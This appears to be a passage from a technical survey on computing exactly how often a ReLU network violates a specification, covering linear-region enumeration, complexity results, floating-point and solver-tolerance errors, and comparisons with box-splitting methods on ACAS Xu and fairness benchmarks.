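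Deeper networks can exceed this limit by a wide margin, even with a single input. Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber (2025), in *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard*, use a "folding map" S made of four ReLU units. For a chosen η below 1/2, S(t) rises from 0 to 1 as t goes from 0 to η, stays at 1 until t reaches 1 − η, and falls back to 0 as t goes to 1. If we feed its output into another function with P linear pieces, the result has 2P + 1 pieces, with P where S rises, one where S is flat, and P where S falls. One fold has three pieces, two folds have seven, and k folds have 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1.

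Ten folds use 40 units and create 2,047 pieces, while a single layer of 40 units can create only 41. Seventy-five folds would use 300 units, as many as an ACAS Xu network has, and create about 7.6 × 10²² pieces.

Trained networks have far fewer regions. One network that Hyperlyve enumerated has one input and 640 units in five layers, but only 236 regions. Yarbrough and colleagues cite Hanin and Rolnick's result that the expected number of regions in a random network grows as Nⁿ/n!, where N is now the total number of units, just as it would if all the units were in one layer. Under this law, each added input also makes enumeration take much longer. With 300 units, going from five inputs to six multiplies the number of regions by about 50.

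*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that when star sets were tested on the large image classifiers VGG16 and VGG19, the size of the input set affected performance more than the size of the network. The pattern is similar on ACAS Xu, where StarV found 376,352 output sets for network 1_6 in property 2's input box, but 500 for network 1_7, which has the same layout, in property 3's much smaller box.

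### How the number of vertices grows

Most exact volume methods work through a polytope's vertices, so the time per region depends on how many it has. McMullen's upper bound theorem gives the largest possible number for a polytope with m facets. In five dimensions it is

2 × C(m − 3, 2)

This limit is 42 vertices for m = 10, 272 for m = 20 and 93,942 for m = 310. An ACAS Xu region would have m = 310 if all ten sides of the input box and all 300 units formed facets. The next table gives the limit for other numbers of inputs, alongside the number of vertices of a box.

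| Inputs | Vertices of a box | Most vertices with 20 facets | Most vertices with 100 facets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 36 | 196 |
| 5 | 32 | 272 | 9,312 |
| 8 | 256 | 2,275 | 3,460,375 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4,004 | 60,990,020 |

For a 784-pixel image, the input box alone has 2⁷⁸⁴ vertices, or about 10²³⁶. The volume of the box is still easy to compute, since it is the product of the side lengths. The difficulty starts with the first cut. Suppose the inputs fill the unit cube and the network has a single ReLU unit, which is off where a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b, with all the weights positive. The volume of the region where it is off is

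sum over cube corners v with a·v ≤ b of (−1)^(number of ones in v) × (b − a·v)ⁿ / (n! × a₁a₂…aₙ)

For x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5 in the unit square, three corners contribute, and the area is (2.25 − 0.25 − 0.25)/2 = 0.875, which is the square's area minus a triangle of 0.125. With 784 inputs, the sum can have nearly 2⁷⁸⁴ terms. Special cases such as equal weights allow shortcuts, but in general the formula is too slow for images. The network has only two regions, so listing them takes almost no time, and all the difficulty is in computing the volume.

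### Removing redundant inequalities

Exact enumeration usually returns more inequalities than a region has facets. The 484,555 paths that nnenum followed form a tree that splits in two at each undecided unit. A tree with that many leaves has an average depth of at least 19, so a path has on average at least 19 inequalities from units, plus ten from the input box. If the regions have at most ten facets on average, as the result for hyperplane arrangements suggests, about two thirds of these 29 inequalities are redundant.

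Redundant inequalities add no vertices, but they can make finding the vertices much slower. The simplest method in five dimensions is to solve every set of five inequalities as equations and keep the solutions that satisfy the rest. Ten inequalities give 252 sets, 29 give 118,755 and 310 give about 23 billion.

A redundant inequality that touches the region at a vertex makes Lawrence's volume formula unusable, just as a duplicate inequality does. In the two-input example, the violating trapezoid has a corner at (1, 0), where the sides x₁ = 1 and x₁ + x₂ = 1 meet. The redundant inequality x₂ ≥ 0 also holds with equality there.

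A linear program can test whether an inequality is redundant by checking whether the others already imply it. Testing all the inequalities on nnenum's paths this way would take at least 14 million linear programs, although a volume sum only needs to remove redundant inequalities from the regions it measures. Hyperlyve instead uses Qhull to find all the facets at once. Yarbrough and colleagues argue that this is faster for low to moderate numbers of inputs. They expect separate linear programs, combined with a quick bounding-box test, to become the better choice as inputs are added, because Qhull's worst-case time grows as m to the power of half the number of inputs.

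### Estimating the missing times

When two inputs vary, each region is a polygon whose area is a short sum over its corners, so enumeration should take nearly all the time. The car-parking example is an extreme case, because the backward search spent most of its 3,175 seconds on empty patterns.

With five inputs, measuring the volume of every region would take nearly as long as listing the regions. On one thread, nnenum took 655 seconds for its 484,555 paths, or about 1.4 milliseconds each. Enge's timings for a nine-dimensional cube total 13.6 milliseconds for finding its 512 vertices and computing its volume. At the same rate per vertex, a region with 42 vertices would take about 1.1 milliseconds. But only the violating regions need to be measured. For network 1_6, only 80,621 of the 376,352 output sets violate property 2, so enumeration would take five or six times as long as computing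 the volumes. These estimates are rough because they combine timings from different computers and leave out the time needed to remove redundant inequalities.

Keeping vertices throughout the computation also seems practical for networks with five inputs. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, the face-lattice method, which keeps them, outperformed exact star sets on the five-input ACAS Xu networks.

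When the input density is uneven, estimating probabilities can instead take longer than enumerating regions. StarV took 1,287 seconds on network 1_6. On 12 threads, nnenum needed at most 408 seconds to follow every path of any ACAS Xu network in the same input box. If StarV enumerates regions about as quickly, it spent more than two thirds of its time estimating Gaussian probabilities. But its enumeration may be slower, and timing the two steps separately would show how its time was divided.

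In the fairness study, computing volumes is the bottleneck even with two or three continuous inputs, because Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues intersect pairs of polytopes and cut them along a grid. If each group's acceptance region consisted of 100 polytopes, they would have to intersect 10,000 pairs. Cutting each intersection along a grid of 1,000 cells would produce up to ten million pieces, although most would be empty.

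With eight inputs, how the time divides between enumeration and volume depends on which step includes finding the vertices. For a random eight-dimensional polytope with 20 inequalities, Enge's timings were 0.26 seconds to find the vertices and 0.015 seconds to apply Lawrence's formula. At that rate, doing both for all 6.4 million regions of the Rejoin network would take about 7.6 hours on 64 cores. Hyperlyve lists the regions in 16 minutes, which already includes finding their vertices. Applying the formula to those vertices would take only another 25 minutes, if its rounding errors were acceptable.

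With ten inputs, computing volumes clearly takes longer than enumerating regions. The floating-point program Vinci took 18 seconds for one ten-dimensional polytope with 25 inequalities. At that rate, measuring every region of a network with as many regions as Rejoin would take about three weeks on 64 cores. As usually expected, enumeration is the bottleneck for deep networks with one or two inputs, and volume computation becomes the bottleneck at around eight to ten inputs. In between, which step takes longer depends on how many regions violate the specification and how the program finds vertices.

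### What the hardness results imply

Complexity theory describes how hard both steps are on the worst possible networks. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions that can each be checked quickly, such as counting the true-or-false assignments that satisfy a Boolean formula. The #P-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in the class.

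Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violating inputs is #P-complete when the inputs come from a finite grid. They use the construction from *Reluplex*, which turns a Boolean formula into a network whose violating inputs match the formula's satisfying assignments one to one. The construction needs one input neuron per variable, so the result applies when the number of input neurons can grow. It doesn't rule out a fast method for networks with five input neurons.

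In their later paper on safe regions, Marzari and colleagues note that listing all the regions is at least as hard as counting them, because the list gives the count. They add that, unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a count within a constant factor of the true one. One reason is that such an algorithm would have to return zero exactly when there are no solutions, so it would solve the ordinary verification problem.

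Ferlez and Shoukry prove that verifying a network with one hidden layer takes time polynomial in the number of units but exponential in the number of inputs. Their algorithm visits every region. When the number of inputs is fixed, each region also has only polynomially many vertices, so summing the volumes takes polynomial time too.

Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions is also #P-hard under all six of their definitions of a region, even for networks with one hidden layer. Their hard cases include networks in which each unit compares two inputs, so each region is determined by which input is larger in each compared pair. If the units compare every pair, each ordering of the inputs has its own region, so ten inputs and 45 units give 10! = 3,628,800 regions. If the units compare only some pairs, counting the regions is as hard as a #P-complete problem about graphs.

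For ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is NP-hard. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the number of regions to within an exponential factor. A program therefore can't always predict quickly how long an enumeration will take. These results do not prove that computing the violation fraction is hard, since a method might find the total volume without counting regions.

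The work of Feischl and colleagues is the most relevant to deep networks with few inputs. They use the folding map to pack a formula with n variables into a single input t. The values t, S(t), S(S(t)) and so on stand for the variables, with values near 0 meaning false and values near 1 meaning true. With η = 0.4, for example, any t between 0.24 and 0.4 encodes "false, true", because t is within 0.4 of 0 and S(t) is within 0.4 of 1. Every assignment of n variables has an interval of length ηⁿ that encodes it.

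A few more layers evaluate the formula. The network outputs 1 throughout the interval of each satisfying assignment, or 0 everywhere if there are none. If an output of at least 0.5 counts as unsafe, the violation fraction is either 0 or at least ηⁿ. A polynomial-time method that could always distinguish these cases would prove P = NP. Each region is an interval, and computing its length takes one subtraction, so all the difficulty is in finding the regions.

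Feischl and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast the error of numerical integration can shrink as running time grows. Their proof assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the claim that, as clauses get longer, no algorithm for satisfiability does much better than trying every assignment. Under this assumption, for any fixed number of inputs, no deterministic algorithm running in time N can guarantee an error that shrinks substantially faster than 1/√N on networks whose width and depth grow with log N. Random sampling achieves essentially this rate.

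Networks with one hidden layer are easier to integrate, and the same paper gives fast algorithms for them. The integral of such a network is a weighted sum of integrals, one per unit, plus a constant. A violation fraction can't be split up this way, because whether an output is unsafe depends on all the units together.

Even writing down an exact answer can be impractical. *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (Myrisiotis, 2026) describes one-input networks that take about n log n bits to specify but whose exact mean squared error takes about 2ⁿ bits. For n = 40, that is about a trillion bits. The result is about squared error, but an exact violation fraction is also a sum over regions of fractions that can have different denominators. This is another reason to keep rounded lower and upper totals instead of one exact fraction.

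### What parallel hardware can do

Both steps parallelize well. Branches of the region tree don't depend on each other, and nnenum ran about 44 times as fast on a 48-core server as on one thread. Extra cores help less when there are few regions. On each of the three networks with fewer than 1,000 regions, either RPM or Relucent was faster than Hyperlyve.

Each region's volume is also a separate calculation. A worker can compute a region's volume on finding it, add that to a running total and discard the polytope, so the program never has to store the full list. Regions with many facets can take much longer than the rest, so it is better to assign regions to workers one at a time than to divide them equally in advance.

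Graphics processors may suit volume sums better than they suit Hyperlyve, which runs entirely on CPU cores. Yarbrough and colleagues mention an existing, highly parallel method that runs on graphics processors, but they could not use it because it returns vertices instead of the inequalities they need. Vertices are more useful for a volume sum, provided the program also records which region each vertex belongs to.

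More processors can't keep up with exponential growth for long. Each extra fold roughly doubles the number of regions, so a program that runs 64 times faster can handle about six more folds in the same time. Extra inputs also add regions. For a random network with 300 units, going from five inputs to six multiplies the expected number of regions by about 50, which uses up most of the gain from 64 processors. Even if the number of regions stayed the same and every region were a box, each extra input would double the number of vertices per region, so the same speed-up would allow only about six more inputs.

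## Numerical error in thin regions

Most programs that sum region volumes use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits, and solvers that satisfy constraints only to within a small tolerance. The resulting errors rarely matter for a region of ordinary size. But a thin region, whose width in some direction is close to or below the solver's tolerance, can be left out of the sum or counted with a badly wrong volume. If violations are rare, thin regions may make up the whole violation fraction.

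Four separate errors can occur:

- The program declares a thin region empty and leaves it out.
- The program keeps a region that is actually empty.
- The volume routine fails on a nearly flat polytope, or loses most of its digits.
- The program measures the network as a function of real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after each operation.

### A violating region half a millionth wide

The two-input example has thin violating regions when the unsafe threshold is just below 1, the largest possible output. Suppose an output y is unsafe if y ≥ 1 − e, for some small positive e. With both units on, the output is 2x₁ − 1, so the violating region is a strip along the right side of the square, where x₁ ≥ 1 − e/2. With one unit on, the region is a triangle with base e and height e/2 in a corner of the square.

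| Units on | Violating area | Area when e = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| both | e/2 − e²/4 | about 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| h₁ only | e²/4 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| h₂ only | e²/4 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Total | e/2 + e²/4 | about 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

When e = 10⁻⁶, the two triangles hold only a millionth of the total, so losing them would hardly matter. Losing the strip would remove almost all of the total, and the strip is only 5 × 10⁻⁷ wide, less than a common default solver tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

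### How much a misplaced facet changes the volume

Suppose a program places one facet of a polytope a distance d too far out. The extra volume is the integral, from 0 to d, of the polytope's cross-section parallel to that facet. For small d the cross-section hardly changes, so

change in volume ≈ d × area of the facet

A slab of width w whose faces have area A has volume wA. If each face is off by d, the volume changes by up to 2dA, a relative error of up to 2d/w.

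Tolerances usually apply to inequalities, not distances. An error of r in the right-hand side of a·x ≤ b moves the hyperplane by r divided by the length of the vector a. The strip's inequality is 2x₁ ≥ 2 − e, so an error of r moves its edge by r/2.

When e = 10⁻⁶, rounding the threshold to the nearest 64-bit number changes the violating area by less than one part in ten billion. Rounding it to the nearest 32-bit number makes the area about 1.3% too large. An error of 10⁻⁶ in the threshold could double the area or reduce it to zero. Ordinary 64-bit rounding is therefore a much smaller danger here than a solver tolerance of that size.

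### Which errors cancel

When two violating regions share a facet, an error in the facet's position moves volume from one region to the other. If both regions use the same computed inequality for the facet, the errors cancel in the sum. At the original threshold of 0.5, suppose the program puts the boundary of h₂ at x₁ = x₂ + 0.001 instead of x₁ = x₂, but keeps the correct output formulas. The trapezoid loses an area of 0.00025, and the top triangle gains almost exactly as much. The total changes by only 0.00000025, because the two output formulas differ slightly near the corner where the shared facet meets the unsafe threshold.

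Errors in the specification boundary don't cancel, because the region on the other side is safe and isn't included in the sum. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.501 reduces the total by 0.00075, about 3,000 times the change caused by the same-sized error in the boundary of h₂.

To benefit from cancellation, a program should compute each shared inequality once and use it for both regions. It also helps if the volume routine doesn't alter each region's facets separately.

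### Solver tolerances

A solver's feasibility tolerance is the largest amount by which a point can violate a constraint and still count as feasible. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, accepts a·x ≤ b if a·x − b is no more than this tolerance, according to *Tolerances and User-Scaling* in its manual. The default is 10⁻⁶, and Gurobi's *FeasibilityTol* gives an allowed range of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻². The open-source solver GLPK has a default of 10⁻⁷. HiGHS, also open-source, has the same default, according to its *Feasibility and optimality*.

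For the strip at e = 10⁻⁶, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ admits any x₁ from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 + 10⁻⁶, a range four times as wide as the strip. The solver isn't designed to seek out such points, so its answers are usually much more accurate than the tolerance requires, but this accuracy isn't guaranteed. Gurobi warns that if a variable can only range from −10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶, the error can be as large as half that range.

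A tolerance loosens the constraints, and the most direct effect is that the solver can accept empty regions. If the unsafe threshold were 1 + 5 × 10⁻⁷, the example network would have no violations, but x₁ = 1 would miss the threshold by less than the tolerance, so the solver could report a violating region. Gurobi's manual gives the simpler example of x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻¹⁰, which the solver may legitimately report as either feasible or infeasible.

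Keeping an empty region adds little error to a volume sum if the program measures the region with the original inequalities. A program that also finds vertices with a tolerance can add a small false volume. For example, no point satisfies x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ −δ, but the three boundary lines form a triangle. If δ is within the tolerance, all three corners pass the check and the program adds an area of δ²/2. That is negligible in most sums, but if the network never violates its specification, the positive total would wrongly indicate that it does.

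### How a thin region disappears

Some programs discard thin regions on purpose. Hyperlyve drops a region if the largest ball inside it has a radius of at most ε. The largest circle inside the strip has a radius of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, so setting ε to 10⁻⁶ would remove the strip and both triangles, and the reported violation fraction would be zero.

Poor scaling can also make a solver report that a non-empty set is empty. Gurobi's manual demonstrates this by randomly multiplying or dividing the columns of a test problem by larger and larger factors, which doesn't change whether a solution exists. The solver found the original optimum with factors of up to 10³, and still found it with factors of up to 10⁷, but warned of a large constraint violation in the second case. With factors of up to 10⁸, it reported "Infeasible or unbounded model".

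Simplifying the problem before solving it can have a similar effect. If Gurobi fixes a variable at one of its bounds, that variable no longer has any tolerance, so a problem on the edge of feasibility can become infeasible.

Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁹ often gives a consistent answer on such problems. However, AIMMS's *Feasibility*, from the manual for a modelling system that can call Gurobi, warns that too low a tolerance may cause Gurobi to wrongly report that a problem is infeasible. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* says that violations can also exceed the tolerance on badly conditioned problems, where small changes in the numbers can greatly change the solution.

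If a program discards a thin region, it loses at most that region's volume, unless it needed to cross the region to reach others. In any number of dimensions, a flat cross-section of a unit cube has at most √2 times the area of a face. A region of width 10⁻⁶ in the cube therefore has a volume of at most about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. One such loss is usually unimportant, but the upper bound for 100,000 of them is 14% of the cube, so the program should at least count the regions it discards.

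Merging a thin piece with its neighbour is safer than discarding it. Suppose a unit's pre-activation over a star set ranges from −10⁻⁸ to 2. If the program treats the unit as on throughout, it keeps the thin piece where the unit is off, and the unit's output there is wrong by at most 10⁻⁸. This error can misclassify only inputs whose network outputs are very close to the unsafe threshold. If the program splits the star and drops the thin piece, it loses all the violating volume in that piece.

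### Qhull on nearly flat polytopes

By default, Qhull deals with rounding errors by merging facets that don't clearly form a convex surface. Each merged facet is thick, with an inner and an outer plane, and the exact hull lies between them. Qhull can instead "joggle" the input, moving each coordinate by a small random amount and trying again with a larger amount if problems remain.

Merging typically leaves a gap between the inner and outer planes of about 30 times the largest rounding error. Joggling starts with changes of 30,000 times that error. If coordinates are around 1 and the rounding error in a distance is about 10⁻¹⁵, the relative error in the strip's area, by the formula 2d/w, is about 10⁻⁷ with merging and 10⁻⁴ with joggling. Both would be good enough for most purposes, but Qhull's manual calls its error bound "empirical instead of theoretical", and neither method limits how thick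 a facet can become. Joggling also changes each region independently, so errors on shared facets no longer cancel.

Finding the vertices may be harder than computing the volume. The fairness study by Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues finds them from the convex hull of dual points, which lie far from the origin when a facet is close to the chosen interior point. If that point is in the middle of the strip, the dual points for the strip's two long sides are about four million units from the origin, and the hull is about eight million units long and four wide. According to Qhull's manual, converting between vertices and inequalities can drop points when the input is narrow. Qhull also prints a warning when its starting simplex is narrow, and a volume program could use that warning to flag the region for checking.

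One of Qhull's published failures is little evidence of how reliable its default settings are. Enge got a wrong volume for a random eight-dimensional polytope using a method that runs Qhull with option Q0. This option ignores precision problems, and according to the manual, the output can then be "arbitrarily bad".

### Cancellation in volume formulas

The terms of Lawrence's volume formula nearly cancelled even for a triangle of ordinary size, and the problem gets much worse for thin regions. The top triangle has corners (1, 1), (1 − e, 1) and (1 − e/2, 1 − e/2). With f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂, the three terms are

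1.5, −(3 − e)²/2 and (3 − 1.5e)²/3

The exact sum of the terms is the area, e²/4. At e = 10⁻⁶, the terms are about 1.5, −4.5 and 3, while the area is 2.5 × 10⁻¹³. Neighbouring 64-bit numbers near 4.5 are 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, which is 0.36% of the area, so a few rounding errors could change the result by about 1%. At e = 10⁻⁸, the area is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, far below that spacing, so the computed area could be zero or negative.

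Most of this error comes from the triangle's distance from the origin. If we move the corner (1, 1) to the origin before applying the formula, the terms become 0, −e²/2 and 3e²/4. They are at most three times the size of the answer, however small e is. A program can also check for lost digits by repeating the calculation with a different f and comparing the results, because the exact volume doesn't depend on f.

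In the study that Enge later repeated, Büeler, Enge and Fukuda (2000) reported that a version of Lawrence's method gave incorrect volumes for two higher-dimensional polytopes. One was the nine-dimensional counterpart of an octahedron, and the other had 15 dimensions and 59 facets.

Other formulas that are exact in theory can also give badly wrong answers in floating point. De Loera and colleagues tested Vinci's fastest method on polytopes whose vertices are (t, t², t³, …) for whole numbers t starting at 5, so some coordinates are much larger than others. With eight vertices, the error was less than one part in ten million in five dimensions, but the result was 12.5% too low in six dimensions and 3.5% too high in seven, where the polytope is a simplex and a single determinant gives its exact volume. With nine to twelve vertices in seven dimensions, Vinci returned zero every time. These polytopes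 are more extreme than most network regions are likely to be, but they show that a result of zero doesn't prove that a region is flat.

### When the deployed network rounds differently

We can bound the effect of rounding in the deployed network by shifting the unsafe threshold. Suppose the deployed network's output never differs from the real-number network's by more than η, and an output y is unsafe if y ≥ t. Then an input is unsafe for the deployed network if the real-number network's output is at least t + η, and safe if that output is below t − η. The deployed network's violation fraction therefore lies between the real-number network's violation fractions for thresholds t + η and t − η.

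If the example network runs in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding the inputs and each operation changes y by less than 2 × 10⁻⁷. At a threshold of 0.5, this changes the violation fraction by at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is negligible compared with the fraction itself, 31%. At a threshold of 1 − 10⁻⁶, the fraction could be between about 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 6 × 10⁻⁷. At a threshold of 1, the fraction in exact arithmetic is zero, but the deployed network could violate the specification on up to 10⁻⁷ of the square.

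The linear regions stay the same, so this calculation doesn't require enumerating them again. The program only has to remeasure those where some outputs fall between the two thresholds.

Rounding can substantially change the fraction of inputs that are unsafe. For example, suppose a network takes one input x between 0 and 1, computes h = max(0, x + 100,000,000) and then outputs y = h − 100,000,000, where y ≥ 0.5 is unsafe. In real numbers, y = x, so half the inputs are unsafe. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding x has no effect, y is always 0, and no input is unsafe.

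Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding errors of this kind in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021). They built networks whose actual robustness differed greatly from what a leading exact verifier computed, and showed how to hide a backdoor that the verifier missed. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard started from an already trained network and found inputs that a verifier had wrongly certified as robust. Both papers concern verifiers' verdicts, but a program that computes volumes under the same assumptions about arithmetic would be open to the same attacks.

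### Recomputing with exact fractions

LattE uses exact fractions throughout, which takes extra computation. A program can avoid much of this by solving each problem in floating point and using fractions only to check the answer. For example, GLPK's exact solver is very slow when it starts from scratch, but it usually needs only a few steps when it starts from the floating-point solution.

To prove that a region has positive volume, one can find a point that strictly satisfies every inequality when checked in exact fractions. To prove that a region is empty, one can multiply its inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them to get a contradiction. With the threshold at 1 + 5 × 10⁻⁷, the inequalities include 2x₁ ≥ 2.0000005 and −x₁ ≥ −1. Adding twice the second to the first gives 0 ≥ 0.0000005, which is false, so the region is empty. Both checks use only simple arithmetic, and a program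 could run them only on regions close to the tolerance.

### Rounding outwards

Outward rounding keeps a lower and an upper limit for every computed number, always rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. This gives a range for each coefficient of an inequality a·x ≤ b. If aᵢ could be wrong by up to rᵢ, b by up to r₀, and the size of xᵢ is at most Xᵢ, the total error is at most

r = r₀ + r₁X₁ + … + rₙXₙ

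Replacing b with b + r in every inequality gives a polytope that contains the true region, and replacing b with b − r gives one inside the true region. The true volume lies between the computed volumes of these two polytopes, provided the volume routine also guarantees bounds on its own error.

However, errors on shared facets no longer cancel, because the outer polytopes overlap and the inner ones leave gaps. Suppose 80,000 violating regions in a unit cube have ten facets each, and each facet's position could be off by up to 10⁻¹³. Since no facet has an area above √2, the total error is at most about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. That would be negligible for a violation fraction of 1%, but it could be as large as the fraction itself if the fraction is 10⁻⁷.

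### Rescaling the region

Rescaling makes a fixed tolerance smaller relative to the region. For ACAS Xu property 3, the distance to the intruder varies by 300 feet, out of a full range of about 60,000. If the full range has length 1, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is about 0.02% of the allowed interval. If a star set represents that interval with a coefficient running from −1 to 1, the same tolerance is 0.00005% of the interval. Gurobi recommends choosing units so that the coefficients span no more than six orders of magnitude. The program should also divide each inequality by the length of its coefficient vector, so that the tolerance measures distance.

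A region can still be thin in a well-scaled box, but the program can stretch it separately. For the strip, replacing x₁ with u = 2(1 − x₁)/e, which runs from 0 to 1, gives a region of area 1 − e/2. Multiplying by e/2 undoes the stretch and gives the correct area, e/2 − e²/4. This avoids measuring a nearly flat shape, but it can't restore digits the program lost while computing the inequalities.

### Leaving doubtful regions in the gap

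A program can also leave doubtful regions undecided. SpaceScanner's lower bound is V, the violating share measured so far, and its upper bound is 1 − S, where S is the safe share measured so far. A region that the program discards or can't measure adds to neither V nor S, so its volume stays in the gap between the bounds. Boetius and colleagues treat undecided boxes this way. If the program could settle everything in the example except the strip, the bounds would be about 5 × 10⁻¹³ and 5 × 10⁻⁷.

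As before, the bounds are sound only if each measured volume has guaranteed bounds. If rounding made S too large by 10⁻⁶, the upper bound in the example would be negative. Leaving regions in the gap also doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network, so the program would have to use the shifted thresholds as well.

### Which tools report an error bound

| Tool | What it reports about numerical error |
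|---|---|
| Gurobi | a warning if the solution clearly violates the constraints |
| Qhull | inner and outer planes, with an empirical error bound |
| Vinci | no error bound |
| LattE | exact fractions, so no rounding error to report |
| SpaceScanner | intervals for each region's volume, which its developers describe as sound |
| Fairness classifiers | no numerical error bound |
| StarV | no published tolerance for its probability estimates |
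| Box method of Boetius and colleagues | sound bounds, but without allowing for floating-point error |

Boetius and colleagues say their method could be extended to cover floating-point errors. StarV's results disagree with random sampling, and its missing tolerance makes the disagreement harder to explain.

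## Comparison with boxes, grid points and random samples

A program can measure how often a network violates its specification without finding any linear regions. It can divide the input set into boxes and prove that the network is safe or unsafe on each one, evaluate the network on a grid, or count unsafe outputs among random inputs. The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths, and grid points and samples need no volumes. But the result is usually a range or an estimate instead of an exact value.

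### Splitting boxes

Branch and bound is a general technique that splits a problem into parts and sets aside each part it can settle. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, the conference version of their 2024 paper, apply it to probabilities. For a violation probability, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the whole input box undecided, a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1.
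2. Take a batch of the undecided boxes with the largest probabilities.
3. Compute guaranteed limits on the network's output over each box.
4. If every output is unsafe, add the box's probability to the lower limit. If every output is safe, subtract it from the upper limit.
5. Split each remaining box in two along one input, and return to step 2.

The gap between the limits is the probability of the undecided boxes, just as SpaceScanner's gap is the mass of the unexplored regions. If the inputs are independent, a box's probability is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. For correlated Gaussian inputs, Boetius and colleagues add a linear layer before the network to turn independent inputs into correlated ones.

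Step 3 uses CROWN, which bounds the network's output between two linear functions of the input. If a unit's pre-activation z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the unit's output never exceeds the line that rises from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. The output is also at least 0 and at least z. CROWN uses z as the lower bound when u is larger than −l, and 0 otherwise.

In the two-input example, take the strip where x₁ is between 0.75 and 1. Both pre-activations range from −0.25 to 1 there, so CROWN uses h₁ ≥ z₁ and h₂ ≥ z₂. Adding these gives y ≥ 2x₁ − 1, which is at least 0.5, so the whole strip violates the specification. One box is enough to prove this, even though the strip contains parts of three linear regions. A cruder method that bounds each unit separately would find only that y is between 0 and 2.

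### Slanted boundaries

The rest of the violating area is harder to measure with boxes because its boundary is slanted. Suppose a program splits every undecided square into four and can compute the exact range of outputs on each square. The table shows the program's progress on the example, whose true violation fraction is 0.3125.

| Smallest side | Decided squares | Undecided squares | Limits on the violation fraction |
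|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 8 | 2 | 0.2500 to 0.3750 |
| 1/8 | 12 | 4 | 0.2813 to 0.3438 |
| 1/16 | 20 | 8 | 0.2969 to 0.3281 |
| 1/512 | 516 | 256 | 0.3120 to 0.3130 |

Each further split halves the gap but doubles the number of undecided squares. After 772 squares, the gap is still about 0.001, while summing the region volumes gives the exact answer from three polytopes.

Narrowing the gap takes more boxes when the network has more inputs. With n inputs, the number of boxes of side s along a slanted boundary grows roughly as 1/sⁿ⁻¹, while the gap shrinks in proportion to s. Halving the gap therefore takes about 16 times as many boxes with five inputs, and 256 times as many with nine.

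The limits converge to the true probability if the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs has zero probability and the program keeps splitting along every input. The splitting rule that works best in practice may stop splitting along some inputs. Boetius and colleagues restore the convergence guarantee by periodically splitting the longest side, with similar running times. The guarantee doesn't cover floating-point error.

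### Results against SpaceScanner, ProVe_SLR and ε-ProVe

In the ACAS Xu robustness study, box splitting took a mean of 18 seconds per problem in the 2024 version of the paper. In the January 2025 version, the mean was 21 seconds, the median was six seconds, and the slowest problem took 209 seconds. SpaceScanner took 33 minutes.

SpaceScanner had the hardware advantage. It ran on a 2017 server processor with up to 46 threads, while Boetius and colleagues used a four-core desktop processor from 2013 and no graphics processor. The two studies used different reference inputs, so the speed-up of 100 times is approximate.

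A second experiment measured the violation fraction for ACAS Xu property 2, where all five inputs vary. It included two tools from Marzari and colleagues. ProVe_SLR also splits boxes, but continues until it finds the exact fraction. ε-ProVe uses random samples and returns an upper limit that holds with 99.9% confidence.

| Network | Boxes, 10 seconds | Boxes, 1 minute | Boxes, 1 hour | ProVe_SLR | ε-ProVe |
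|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4_3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | at most 3.61% (65 s) |
| 4_9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | at most 0.73% (20 s) |
| 5_8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | at most 4.52% (57 s) |

The one-hour ranges for the three networks don't overlap, so their ranking is certain. The randomised ranges in the first section were not enough to rank any of the networks. ProVe_SLR's times come from a newer computer with a graphics processor, so its disadvantage would be larger on equal hardware.

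ε-ProVe is more competitive. Over all 36 cases, box splitting found a tighter upper limit in less time in only 13, though its limits are certain.

### FairSquare and discrete inputs

FairSquare is an older fairness verifier that also divides the input space into boxes, but it refines them with an SMT solver, which is slow. Boetius and colleagues compared the two on the same computer, using 18 problems from FairSquare's benchmark. The networks in these problems use two or three inputs to predict whether a person has a high salary, and have only one or two hidden units.

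Box splitting solved all 18 problems, the slowest in 56 seconds. FairSquare exceeded the 15-minute limit on four. On the 14 that both solved, the median time was four seconds for box splitting and 44 seconds for FairSquare.

The same benchmark shows that a verdict can depend on the input distribution. Every network passes under the original distributions, which give some probability to impossible values such as negative ages. When the inputs are restricted to realistic ranges, the three-input network fails the demographic parity test under two of the three distributions.

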